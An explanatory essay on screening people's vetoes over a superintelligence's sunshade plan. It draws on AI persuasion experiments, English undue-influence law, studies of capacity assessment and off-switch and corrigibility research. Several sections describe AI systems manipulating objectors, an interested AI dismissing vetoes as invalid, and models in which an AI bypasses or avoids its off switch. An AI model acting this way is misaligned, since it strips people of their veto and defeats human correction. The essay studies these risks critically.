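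The original chatbot lied to the woman. Suppose a second one tells her nothing false, but messages her every hour of the night until she agrees to refuse so that she can sleep. Suppose a third learns that her grandparents starved in a famine and builds an accurate case against the shade around that memory.

The deception account covers only the chatbot that lies. The bypassing account covers the chatbot that wears her down, but arguably not the one that lies, because she still uses her reason to draw a sensible conclusion from a false premise. The exploitation account covers the third chatbot, but not the one that lies if it told everyone the same lie and didn't aim it at any weakness. It's unclear, though, whether a fear of famine is a weakness in someone whose family lived through one. She may take crop failure more seriously than other people do.

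If manipulation means deceiving people or bypassing their judgment, the first two chatbots count as manipulative, which seems right. But deception normally requires an intention to mislead. If the rival sincerely believed the claim about farming, nobody deceived the woman, even though she heard the same words and formed the same false belief. It would be odd to count her veto if the rival was sincere but not if the rival meant to mislead her, since nothing about her is different.

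The Court of Appeal avoided this problem by including innocent misinformation. If a screen did the same, the source of a false belief wouldn't matter. The assessor would be testing whether people's beliefs are true, and deciding what is true, rather than testing for manipulation. Requiring proof of a deliberate lie would let some mistaken vetoes through, but it would stop the assessor from treating every disagreement about the climate as a defect.

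### How persuasive AI is now

AI systems can already change people's minds better than skilled humans can, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The UK government's AI Security Institute supported the work, and several of the researchers are based there.

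In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had time to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

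| Human persuaders | Average shift, in points, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to different groups of humans.

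The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The number of claims a partner made predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods, as the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the partner had lied or made things up.

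The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the same charity raised it by 7 pence. Behaviour matters here because casting or withholding a veto is an act, and the researchers cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated.

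Most of the effect on attitudes wore off. In September 2026, typically ten months later, the researchers again questioned 2,782 people from the first three experiments. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also did not detect any effect on a new donation decision four and a half months after the original one.

The researchers tested systems such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on paid volunteers who were talking to strangers about matters with little at stake for them. These experiments can't settle how persuasive a superintelligence would be. It might talk to someone every day for years, in a voice she liked, and be far more persuasive than the systems tested. Or there may be a ceiling on persuasion, since people can read only so many claims in 14 minutes.

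These experiments do reveal a gap in the legal tests, though. Judges look for exhaustion, fear or a domineering relative, but the participants were ordinary volunteers in a short chat that they could end after two exchanges. By Lord Donaldson's standard, nearly all of them made their own decisions, even though false claims moved them about as much as true ones.

### Correcting a planted belief

Giving the misled woman accurate information helps only if it can change the belief the chatbot gave her. There is some evidence that it can. Hackenburg and colleagues cite Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), who found that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper in which Costello and colleagues found that AI can talk people *into* conspiracy theories.

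A successful correction is therefore weak evidence that the woman now understands the matter. Suppose the superintelligence gives her 37 accurate claims about harvests in 15 minutes, and she withdraws her veto. If 37 inaccurate claims would have persuaded her just as well, the superintelligence has replaced the belief planted by the rival's chatbot with another planted belief, which happens to be true.

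If only the superintelligence can confirm that its claims are accurate, nobody else can tell an honest correction from a second deception. So even if truth is what counts, nobody else can verify that she now has the accurate information that informed consent is supposed to provide.

To make its influence less suspect, a corrector could write at human length and speed, although the experiments suggest that it would still persuade as well as a coached debater. It would do better to give her evidence she can check, such as harvest records from years when volcanic haze dimmed the sun. The rival could have a chance to answer. She could also choose who explains the matter to her, perhaps an agronomist from her own region, though he adds nothing if he only repeats the superintelligence's forecast. Warning her that an AI wrote the messages would probably not be enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues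 report that such labels have not been found to make messages less persuasive.

Waiting could also help. If persuasion fades as it did in the follow-up, an answer she gives several months after her last conversation with either machine reflects her own view better than one she gives the same afternoon. But the experiments dealt with opinions on British policy, and fear for one's livelihood may last much longer.

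If she still refuses, the assessor shouldn't discount her veto just because the lie may still have some influence on her thinking. Her upbringing and the newspaper she reads influence it too, and no correction could remove all such influences.

### *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge*

So far we have assumed that the manipulator is an outsider who wants the plan to fail. The superintelligence has far more opportunity to manipulate people, because they depend on it for their information and it is asking them to agree to the plan.

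English law has a rule for cases where a dominant party obtains another person's agreement. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords decided eight appeals about wives, most of whom had put up their share of the family home as security for their husbands' business debts. When the banks tried to take the homes, the wives said their husbands had used undue influence, which means abusing one's influence over another person.

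A person who alleges undue influence normally has to prove it, but Lord Nicholls explained that two facts together will usually shift the burden of producing evidence to the other party. The first is that she placed trust and confidence in him, or that he had gained ascendancy over her. The second is that the transaction calls for an explanation because ordinary motives do not readily account for it. A child's gift of almost everything she owns to a parent would need explaining in this way, though a Christmas present would not. Once both facts are established, the other party has to show that he didn't abuse his position, and she need not point to any threat or act of pressure.

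The law conclusively presumes influence in some relationships, such as those between doctor and patient or solicitor and client. *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025), a barristers' bulletin that covers a Supreme Court ruling of June 2025, still lists *Etridge* among the most prominent cases.

People who rely on a superintelligence for information about the climate are in much the same position as patients, so the first fact would nearly always hold. The second is less clear. Wanting a cooler planet is an ordinary motive for agreeing to the shade, just as Lord Nicholls thought that wives often have good reasons for backing their husbands' businesses. Agreement alone would therefore not raise the presumption.

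Two other features might suggest manipulation. One is how much people give up. If the shade consists of mirrors that only the superintelligence can steer, they are giving it lasting control over their sunlight. The other is the near-unanimity. With four objectors among eight billion people, 99.99999995 per cent have gone along with the plan. No free election has ever come close to that, so an assessor should ask how it happened.

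The superintelligence would then have to show that people agreed freely. It could publish its conversations with them. It could also not talk to a large random group, let other advisers explain the shade to that group, and see whether its members objected at the same rate as everyone else. If one in a thousand of the group refused, it would look as if the system had produced the near-unanimity among everyone else.

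A dominant party can also cite independent advice, but Lord Nicholls warned that someone may fully understand a transaction and still be acting under undue influence. The wives' lawyers argued that solicitors' advice was often perfunctory and that the system was "a charade". A second AI from the same company, trained on the same data, might protect people just as little.

The analogy has limits. In *Re T*, Butler-Sloss and Lord Justice Staughton both thought that the property cases on undue influence did not apply to medical decisions. Staughton remarked that a wife who guarantees her husband's debts is not in the same situation as a patient who needs treatment. But consenting to the sunshade looks more like the wife's guarantee, since it allows somebody else's project to go ahead. The presumption of undue influence fits a veto less well, because it exists to protect the person under influence.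 In *Etridge*, the wives themselves asked to be released. If an assessor used the presumption against the misled woman, it would cancel her veto at the request of people who disliked it.

### Screening the people who said yes

A screen that examines only vetoes favours action, even if the assessor makes no mistakes. Suppose five people on an island of 1,000 would veto a plan for good reasons, but the superintelligence talks them out of it with misleading reassurances. Meanwhile, a rival tricks five other islanders into vetoing the plan. Without the screen, those vetoes block the plan. With it, the assessor correctly discounts them and the plan goes ahead, although the first five would have stopped it if nobody had misled them.

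Everyone who can cast a valid veto has the power to block the plan, including those who end up consenting. A manipulator who talks a likely objector into consenting therefore removes a decisive refusal, and anyone who wants the plan to go ahead has every reason to try this before the objection is made. Defenders of one-sided screening can point out that only a veto decides the matter for everyone, so it seems sensible to examine the people who cast one. But the same reasoning applies to people who could have cast a valid veto and consented instead.

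This kind of influence also doesn't require lies. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) simulated people who took recommendations from truthful, non-coercive AI systems. In their models, the AI could change people's values drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. Simple simulations are weak evidence about real people, but these suggest that an assessor who checks only the final conversation for falsehoods could miss years of gradual steering.

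Screening eight billion assents individually seems hopeless, and a sample would probably miss rare cases of manipulation unless it were very large. Suppose manipulation has suppressed one valid veto per million people, or 8,000 in total. A random sample of 10,000 people would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including anyone affected. For a 95 per cent chance, the assessor would have to examine about three million people and be able to recognise the manipulation. The superintelligence could examine everyone, but it is the suspected manipulator.

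*Etridge* suggests an approach that requires less investigation. The House of Lords did not expect banks to find out whether a husband was bullying his wife. Lord Nicholls thought that such questions would outrage many wives, and that solicitors usually lacked the information to reach a useful answer. Instead, whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, the bank must take reasonable steps to make sure that somebody has explained the practical implications to her. Because the rule covers every such wife, a bank that follows it isn't accusing anyone. A screen could likewise give everybody the same independent explanation and waiting period before they answer, whichever way they are leaning.

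That would reduce manipulation but not prevent it, as Lord Nicholls admitted of his own rule. A superintelligence also calls for a further safeguard. In *Etridge*, the husband persuaded his wife to sign, and the bank relied on her signature. The superintelligence both persuades the person and relies on their decision, so someone else should arrange the explanation.

Applying the same tests to both answers would still favour going ahead with the plan. Finding a no defective removes an obstacle, while finding a yes defective changes nothing, because under a veto rule the plan never needed that person's yes. To give the two findings comparable effect, the assessor would have to go back to the people whose yes was defective, give them independent advice, and hold the plan until they had answered again.

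## How often a screen would be wrong

Whichever tests the designers choose, the assessor will sometimes misjudge an objector. She might discount the veto of a competent person whom nobody had coerced or deceived (a wrongful dismissal), or let a defective veto stand (a wrongful retention). In the sunshade case, she would wrongly dismiss the religious objector's veto if she mistook his faith for a delusion. If she wrongly retained the veto of the man who fears a weapon, he would stop the sunshade.

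Medical statistics has standard measures for both errors. A screen's *sensitivity* is the share of defective vetoes that it catches, so a screen with 90 per cent sensitivity wrongly retains one in ten defective vetoes. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of sound vetoes that it wrongly dismisses. Its *predictive value* is the share of dismissed vetoes that were defective. Someone who has lost her veto would care most about the predictive value, which depends on both how good the screen is and how common defective vetoes are.

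### How well doctors do

The closest evidence comes from doctors' judgements of whether patients can decide about treatment. Sessums, Zembrzuska and Jackson (2011), in *Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?*, reviewed 43 studies of adults without severe mental illness. Clinicians recognised incapacity in only 42 per cent of the patients who lacked capacity. But they were 7.9 times as likely to find incapacity in these patients as in patients who had capacity (the positive likelihood ratio).

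*Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice* attributes the 42 per cent figure to eight studies and says it is unclear whether doctors fail to notice incapacity or are reluctant to diagnose it. If reluctance is the reason, an AI assessor without it might catch many more cases, but it might also wrongly judge more people incapable.

Doctors often disagree with each other, too. In *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimer's Disease*, Marson and colleagues (1997) had five experienced physicians watch videotaped interviews with 16 healthy older people and 29 patients with mild Alzheimer's, and judge each person's capacity to consent. Agreement was 98 per cent for the healthy people but only 56 per cent for the patients. Kappa for the patients was 0.14, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

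The same thing happens with other conditions. *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa* gave physicians in Japan, the UK and the USA a description of one patient. In each country, between 23 and 35 per cent thought the patient had no capacity, and most of the others thought the patient was impaired but could still decide.

Assessors agree more about patients on psychiatric wards. Okai and colleagues (2007), in *Mental capacity in psychiatric patients*, reviewed 37 papers and found high agreement between assessors, even though the papers used 29 different tools. Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues (2024), in *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients*, added 20 newer studies and again found strong agreement. They warn that assessors in these studies used structured interviews, which may have made them more consistent than doctors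 in ordinary practice. They also note that assessors disagree more when a patient's capacity fluctuates or is borderline, which probably explains much of the disagreement about mild Alzheimer's. The woman with dementia, who can hold an explanation in mind for a few minutes, is this sort of case.

Okai and colleagues list refusing treatment among the strongest risk factors for incapacity. People who lack capacity may refuse more often, but Marcó-García and colleagues report that some professionals equate refusal with incapacity. Everyone who casts a veto has refused something, so an assessor who equates the two could fail nearly all of them.

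### Testing a million people

Suppose assessors as accurate as these clinicians tested a million healthy older people. Sessums and colleagues put incapacity in that group at 2.8 per cent, or 28,000 people. The false-positive rate is the sensitivity divided by the likelihood ratio, 0.42 / 7.9, or about 5.3 per cent.

| | Assessor finds incapacity | Assessor finds capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 28,000 people who lack capacity | 11,800 | 16,200 |
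| 972,000 people who have capacity | 51,700 | 920,300 |

Fewer than one in five findings of incapacity would be correct. The assessors rarely misjudge a competent person, but there are about 35 competent people for every incapable one, so even rare mistakes would outnumber the correct findings. On a hospital ward, where the same review found that 26 per cent of patients lacked capacity, nearly three quarters of the findings would be correct.

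These numbers are rough. The likelihood ratio could plausibly be from 2.7 to 13, so between 7 and 27 per cent of the findings would be correct. Doctors may also do better with healthy people, whom Marson's physicians found easy to judge. But even if only 2 per cent of competent people failed, that would be about 19,400 people, still more than the roughly 11,800 incapable people whom the assessors caught.

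A more serious objection is that the people who cast vetoes are not a random sample. If half of all objectors lacked capacity, 89 per cent of the findings of incapacity would be correct. A screen that examined only objectors might therefore do well on a good plan, which few competent people would oppose. If the plan was bad, many competent people would object, and a larger share of the dismissals would be wrong, so a good record on harmless plans would make the screen look more reliable than it would be on a harmful one.

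Sessums and colleagues recommend a structured interview called the Aid to Capacity Evaluation. Its published likelihood ratios imply a sensitivity of about 81 per cent and a false-positive rate of about 9.5 per cent. Among the same million people, it would identify nearly twice as many who lacked capacity, but it would also wrongly fail about 92,600 competent people instead of 51,700.

### Catching every defective veto

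When one veto is enough to block a plan, the screen has to catch all the defective ones. Suppose there are *k* of them, the screen's sensitivity is *s*, and its errors are independent, so that missing one veto makes it no more likely to miss another. The chance of catching them all is then

s^k

If ten vetoes are defective, assessors with a 42 per cent chance of catching each one have a 0.02 per cent chance of catching all ten. With the structured interview, the chance of catching all ten is about 12 per cent. If a thousand are defective, even a screen with a 99.9 per cent chance of catching each one has only a 37 per cent chance of catching them all. If one person in 8,000 worldwide cast a defective veto, there would be a million defective vetoes, and the screen's miss rate could be no higher than about seven in ten million for it to have an even chance of catching them all.

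So if errors are independent, a screen can make unanimity workable only when defective vetoes are very rare or the assessor is almost perfect. Supporters of screening might want to make the test harder to pass so that it excludes more objectors, but this would also exclude many competent people. Suppose that competent and incapable people's scores follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, placed to match the clinicians' record. Raising the pass mark until the test catches 90 per cent of incapable people would also fail about 45 per cent of competent people. Catching 99.9 per cent would fail about 95 per cent of competent people, which would all but abolish the veto.

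Nobody would have to cheat to do this, because researchers already get very different counts from reasonable-looking standards. Marcó-García and colleagues describe a sample of 215 psychiatric inpatients in which 1.9 per cent (about four people) were totally incapable of consenting to treatment according to a questionnaire, but 34.9 per cent (75 people) lacked capacity under Irish legal criteria. In *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent*, 31 of 37 patients fell short on at least one ability when the researchers based the pass marks on healthy people's scores, but only 23 did when they used expert judgment.

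The designers could instead let a plan go ahead despite a few hundred vetoes that passed the screen. This would allow for vetoes the screen should have rejected, without wrongly disqualifying a larger number of competent people, but the rule would no longer require unanimity.

If the screen's errors are independent, a sound objection is more likely to survive when several people share it. At a false-positive rate of 5.3 per cent, a lone competent objector has about a one in 19 chance of losing her veto. If three competent people share the objection, the chance that all three lose their vetoes is about 0.015 per cent. Some of them may still lose their vetoes unjustly, but the plan will almost certainly stay blocked.

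### One assessor for everybody

That protection disappears if the errors are correlated, meaning that a mistake about one objector makes the same mistake about others more likely. Suppose a thousand people share the religious objector's belief about the sun. If a thousand separate assessors each have a 5.3 per cent chance of mistaking it for a delusion, about 53 objectors lose their vetoes and the rest still block the shade. If a single AI assesses all thousand and has a 5.3 per cent chance of making this mistake systematically, either they all keep their vetoes or they all lose them, in which case the shade may go ahead.

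The average number of wrongful dismissals is the same in both cases, so an average error rate would not distinguish them. A screen's designers would need to know how its errors cluster.

Correlation also makes the calculation about defective vetoes more favourable. An AI that always recognises a certain kind of memory loss will catch a thousand such cases as easily as one. A single consistent assessor may therefore be the only kind of assessor that could make unanimity workable, but when it is wrong about one member of a group, it will tend to be wrong about all of them.

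Language models already show this consistency. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on written summaries of 234 people whom Turkish courts had referred for assessment. A board of three specialists had recommended full guardianship for about two thirds of them. The models recommended it for 88 to 94 per cent of those people, and wrongly recommended it for 10 to 18 per cent of the others. When asked again a month later, they gave the same answer 94 to 97 per cent of the time.

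When a model recommended full guardianship, the board had done the same at least 92 per cent of the time. But that figure depends on how many of the people assessed needed a guardian. If only 2.8 per cent of those tested lacked capacity, only about one in five findings of incapacity would be correct, even at the best of the models' error rates. The share of correct findings might be higher in practice, since many of the people the models got wrong were borderline cases.

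The models' mistakes also tended toward full guardianship. For 27 people, the board had recommended a type of guardianship that Turkish law grants at the person's own request, on grounds such as old age or serious illness. The models were right about only around 30 per cent of these people, and usually recommended full guardianship instead. This was partly because the summaries did not record whether anyone had asked for a guardian. Aydogan and colleagues think the models also gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to the abilities people still had. A screen with the same tendency would take vetoes away from people who had a diagnosis but could still decide.

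Asking several AIs may not help much, because they can agree with one another and still disagree with physicians. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, gave three older models and five physicians 44 invented cases about patients' autonomy, including some about capacity and refusal. The models agreed well with one another (a kappa of 0.73), as did the physicians (0.77), but the models' agreement with the physicians' majority view ranged from 0 to 0.32. Better prompts raised that agreement to between 0.73 and 0.82, though the researchers tested the prompts on the same 44 cases they had used to improve them.

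Models also share errors in other fields. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

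Forecasting and law exams are not capacity assessments, and a superintelligence may fail in different ways from these systems. But there is no sign yet that greater accuracy solves the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate models had more correlated errors.

Biased training data can cause a shared error. Marcó-García and colleagues cite two studies in which assessors found capacity less often in Black patients than in white patients. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for diagnosis, self-harm and substance misuse, but the reviewers want more research on whether the assessors were biased. If they were, an AI trained on their records could repeat the bias everywhere it was used. MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence*, warn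 that AI could magnify even a slight bias, and that doctors who all used the same tool might create "a specious sense of standardization".

Human reviewers could catch some of these errors if they don't simply defer to the machine. In a small part of Aydogan's study, two specialists revised their first answer in 13.3 per cent of cases when working alone and in 6.7 per cent when they could see a model's recommendation. The recommendation may have helped them answer correctly the first time, or made them less inclined to reconsider.

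### What to check the assessor against

Measuring any of these error rates requires knowing which vetoes were really defective. In the research on doctors, the reference was usually the opinion of other doctors. The review by Sessums and her colleagues relied on forensic or expert psychiatric evaluation, according to a summary from the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. But Marson and colleagues concluded from disagreements among the physicians in their study that such judgments are not a gold standard for patients with dementia.

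This is a bigger problem when the assessor may be better than the experts. Suppose a superintelligence decides the woman with dementia can't weigh the information about the shade, and a panel of psychiatrists decides she can. The system may have noticed something they missed, or it may be wrong. MacIntyre and colleagues suggest that a doctor who overrules an AI with a consistently good record could harm patients. However, if the record measures only how often the AI agreed with doctors, it is weak evidence of who is right when they disagree.

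Judges rely on the same experts, so court rulings are less independent than they look. *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* examined 131 judgments. In 90 per cent of those with expert evidence, the judge accepted at least some of it.

We could also wait for people to recover and ask them again. In one study that Marcó-García and colleagues review, the share of psychiatric inpatients who lacked capacity fell from 24 per cent at admission to 5 per cent at follow-up. But if someone still refuses after recovering, that shows what she wants now, and she may have been unable to decide when she first refused. The woman with dementia is unlikely to recover.

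Unanimity requires a very accurate screen, which makes testing it harder. To be 95 per cent confident that a screen misses fewer than one defective veto in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 vetoes known to be defective, and the screen would have to catch every one. If experts had wrongly labelled 1 per cent of those vetoes as defective, a flawless screen would seem to miss ten in a thousand and would fail the test.

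An assessor's modesty doesn't remove the need to check its decisions. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska et al., 2026) compared language models with human experts on decisions about support for people with neurodevelopmental disorders. The models scored much higher than the experts on self-reported intellectual humility, but these scores were unrelated to how consistent the models' decisions were.

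Testers could still find some errors without knowing the right answer. They could give the assessor two interviews that are identical except that one person vetoes the shade and the other assents, or that one belongs to a large religion and the other to a tiny one. If the assessor finds only one of them incapable, it is wrong about one of them. Paired interviews reveal only the biases that somebody has thought to test for. Testers could also check the simpler parts of a finding, for example by asking the woman with dementia to repeat the explanation after five minutes. It is much harder to check whether she has weighed it properly.

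## When the assessor wants the action to go ahead

The doctors in those studies had no stake in whether a patient passed. But the obvious candidate to screen vetoes on the sunshade is the superintelligence that proposed it. It expects the shade to do a great deal of good, and each veto it dismisses makes the shade more likely to go ahead. This stake can matter even if the superintelligence is neither selfish nor dishonest, as a simple game shows.

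### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose only aim is to benefit a particular human. The robot is considering an action but isn't sure she would like the result. It can act at once, bypassing her off switch; switch itself off, which scores zero; or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

If she is rational, meaning that she allows whatever would benefit her and stops whatever wouldn't, the robot never does worse by waiting. Her permission would show that the action is good for her, and her refusal would stop the robot from harming her. If the robot is already very confident about whether the action is good for her, it gains less by waiting but still does no worse.

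Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, repeats an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is thinking of booking Alice an expensive hotel. He thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking is worth 10 on average, but asking her first is worth 18, because she will turn the hotel down if she would dislike it. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5, so Rob still asks, though asking is only slightly better.

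Rob therefore defers because he is unsure what Alice wants and trusts her to choose well. If he were certain what she wanted, he would defer only if she were perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler is a very poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

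Few people would object to a screen that discounted the toddler's veto, but a superintelligence might discount the vetoes of a large part of humanity on the same grounds.

### How sure the AI is

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let the human be wrong at any given rate, which makes it easy to calculate who would count as a toddler. Suppose an AI gives its plan a probability *p* of gaining 10, and expects it to lose 20 otherwise. The human judges the plan wrongly with probability *e*, whether it is good or bad. Acting at once is worth

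10p − 20(1 − p)

If the AI asks first, a good plan goes ahead unless she errs, and a bad one goes ahead only if she errs. Asking is worth

10p(1 − e) − 20(1 − p)e

Asking is better than acting when

e < 20(1 − p) / (10p + 20(1 − p))

| AI's confidence in its plan | Value of acting at once | Human error rate below which it asks |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 2.0% |

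At 70 per cent confidence, the AI would consult almost anyone who is right more than half the time. At 99 per cent, it would bypass someone who is right 97 times out of 100. The standard she has to meet rises with the AI's confidence, even though her judgement hasn't changed. This is a version of the relative standard of competence that Wikler warned about, and the AI arrives at it without any theory of who deserves to rule.

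If the AI's confidence is justified, bypassing her produces better results on average. But suppose it is 99 per cent sure of plans that succeed 70 per cent of the time, and she errs 10 per cent of the time. It then acts without asking and gains an average of 1, whereas asking would have gained 5.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident AI will be difficult to correct, but they also warn against making it very unsure of itself, because it would then be ineffective.

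The AI is more willing to ask when failure would be worse. If failure meant a loss of 900 instead of 20, an AI that was 99 per cent sure would consult anyone who erred less than about 48 per cent of the time. This is somewhat reassuring for the sunshade, where failure could be disastrous, but the AI would be relying on its own estimate of how bad failure would be.

The sunshade also differs from the game because eight billion people have an off switch, so a defective veto would almost certainly block even a good plan. Asking everybody would then be worth almost nothing, and an AI that reasoned like the robot would ask only if it thought the plan had little value anyway. If it expected the shade to do good, it would have a strong incentive to get around the veto. If its designers had forced it to respect every *valid* veto, it could still influence which vetoes were valid.

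### Values missing from the AI's model

The AI has to estimate *e*, which the calculation so far treats as known. To estimate how often an objector is wrong, it has to judge what she is trying to achieve.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied robots that infer what a human wants from her orders and then decide whether to obey. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise it does better by sometimes disobeying, and the more erratic she is, the more it eventually gains from doing so. This is a fairly strong argument for screening, provided the robot understands her.

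They then simulated robots that had the wrong model of her preferences. The simulated human cared about ten features of an outcome. Robots whose models left out some of these features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than blind obedience.

A robot of this kind follows an order only if some set of values in its model would make that order the best one. If the superintelligence's model includes temperature, harvests and daylight but not the sanctity of the sun, no values in it can explain the religious objector's refusal. The refusal then looks like a mistake and makes him look prone to error. An AI trained on human writing would surely know about religion, but it might not know about a value that only one person holds and has never written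 down.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect this problem. It obeys every order for a while and checks whether each one, taken by itself, makes sense under its model. If many don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. Until robots have better models, Milli and colleagues want them to "err on the side of obedience". An assessor could apply the same check to itself. If it found a third of objectors irrational, it should doubt its own idea of what people care about.

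Later work has found more reasons why an AI might not defer. Hadfield-Menell's game assumes the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one example, an AI has code that would delete a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the AI knows which system the code suits. Code for the new system would crash an old computer, while code for the old system does little harm on a new one. Although the user is perfectly rational, the best arrangement is for the AI to ask her about code for the new system and run code for the old system without asking, so it bypasses her half the time. This scores 1.75 on average, compared with 1 if the AI always asks.

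Garber and colleagues also prove that if the AI knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer to her. A superintelligence would know more about the climate than any objector, but objectors would still know how much the sun matters to them. If the system could read even that from their brains, the same insight into minds that would make it a good assessor would leave it no reason to ask them. Explaining more to people would not reliably fix this, since Garber and colleagues found cases where a better-informed human led the AI to defer less.

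Neth adds that an AI might not value learning what people want. One designed to be especially careful about worst cases can prefer to avoid evidence that might mislead it. An AI that wants to learn may still mishear the answer. In the second hotel example, asking is worth only 0.5 more than booking, so Rob should stop asking if he mistakes Alice's yes for a no, or her no for a yes, more than about 1.2 per cent of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, when humans are fallible, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what they want.

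### When the AI's goal is wrong

The AI in these models is at least trying to benefit the human. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers what happens if a programming error has given it the wrong goal. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.)

In his example, there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody has put a plus where a minus should be, so that the AI counts a particular disaster as a benefit. The AI doesn't account for this possibility. The human sees it heading for the disaster and orders it to shut down, but it ignores her because carrying on gets a higher score under its faulty scoring. The disaster is a loss of 50 and happens 5 per cent of the time, so the average loss is 2.5. Since nobody can gain more than 2 from the game, the human would be better off not playing.

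Carey then makes the AI shut down whenever the human tells it to, whatever it calculates. This works, and she can now expect to gain 0.9. But if the faulty AI can avoid the situation in which she can give the order, it does, and the disaster happens anyway. Rewarding the AI for shutting down doesn't solve the problem, because a large reward makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong. With a reward that only makes up for what it would lose by shutting down, the AI still avoids the situation whenever doing so offers even a tiny benefit.

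A screen that the AI runs itself could be this kind of detour. Suppose the designers hard-code a rule that the superintelligence must stop if anybody casts a valid veto, but let it decide which vetoes are valid. It could go ahead without ever breaking the rule by finding every veto invalid, and it could do so sincerely. An error that led it to propose a harmful sunshade would probably also make the people who refused the shade seem irrational to it, since they would be turning down something it scored highly. Correlated errors between assessors were already a concern, but here the screen's errors would be correlated with the plan's, so the screen would tend to fail when people most needed their vetoes.

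Carey concludes that a shutdown button is for when every other safeguard has failed. It should therefore depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that people have checked, and not on the AI having the right beliefs and goals. A small module is enough to count refusals, but judging whether someone has weighed the information properly takes most of what the AI knows about people.

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an AI can have reason to weaken people's power to override it even if its goal rules out harming them.

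### Building an AI that accepts correction

An AI might instead value correction for its own sake. Researchers call such a system corrigible because it lets people change it or shut it down. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes making this an AI's only goal instead of trying to teach it all of human ethics. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes a small set of values under which the AI must not stop people from pressing its off button. He claims to prove that the AI would stay correctable and beneficial as long as people were reasonably vigilant.

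*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to change how an AI scores its actions, which can be applied to almost any goal. The AI predicts how well each action would do if the AI could block changes to its goal without giving anything up, and picks the action with the best prediction. Actually blocking a change gains the AI nothing, because every action is already scored as if the AI could block changes. The method produced corrigible behaviour in simple grid-based simulations and in language models prompted to use it.

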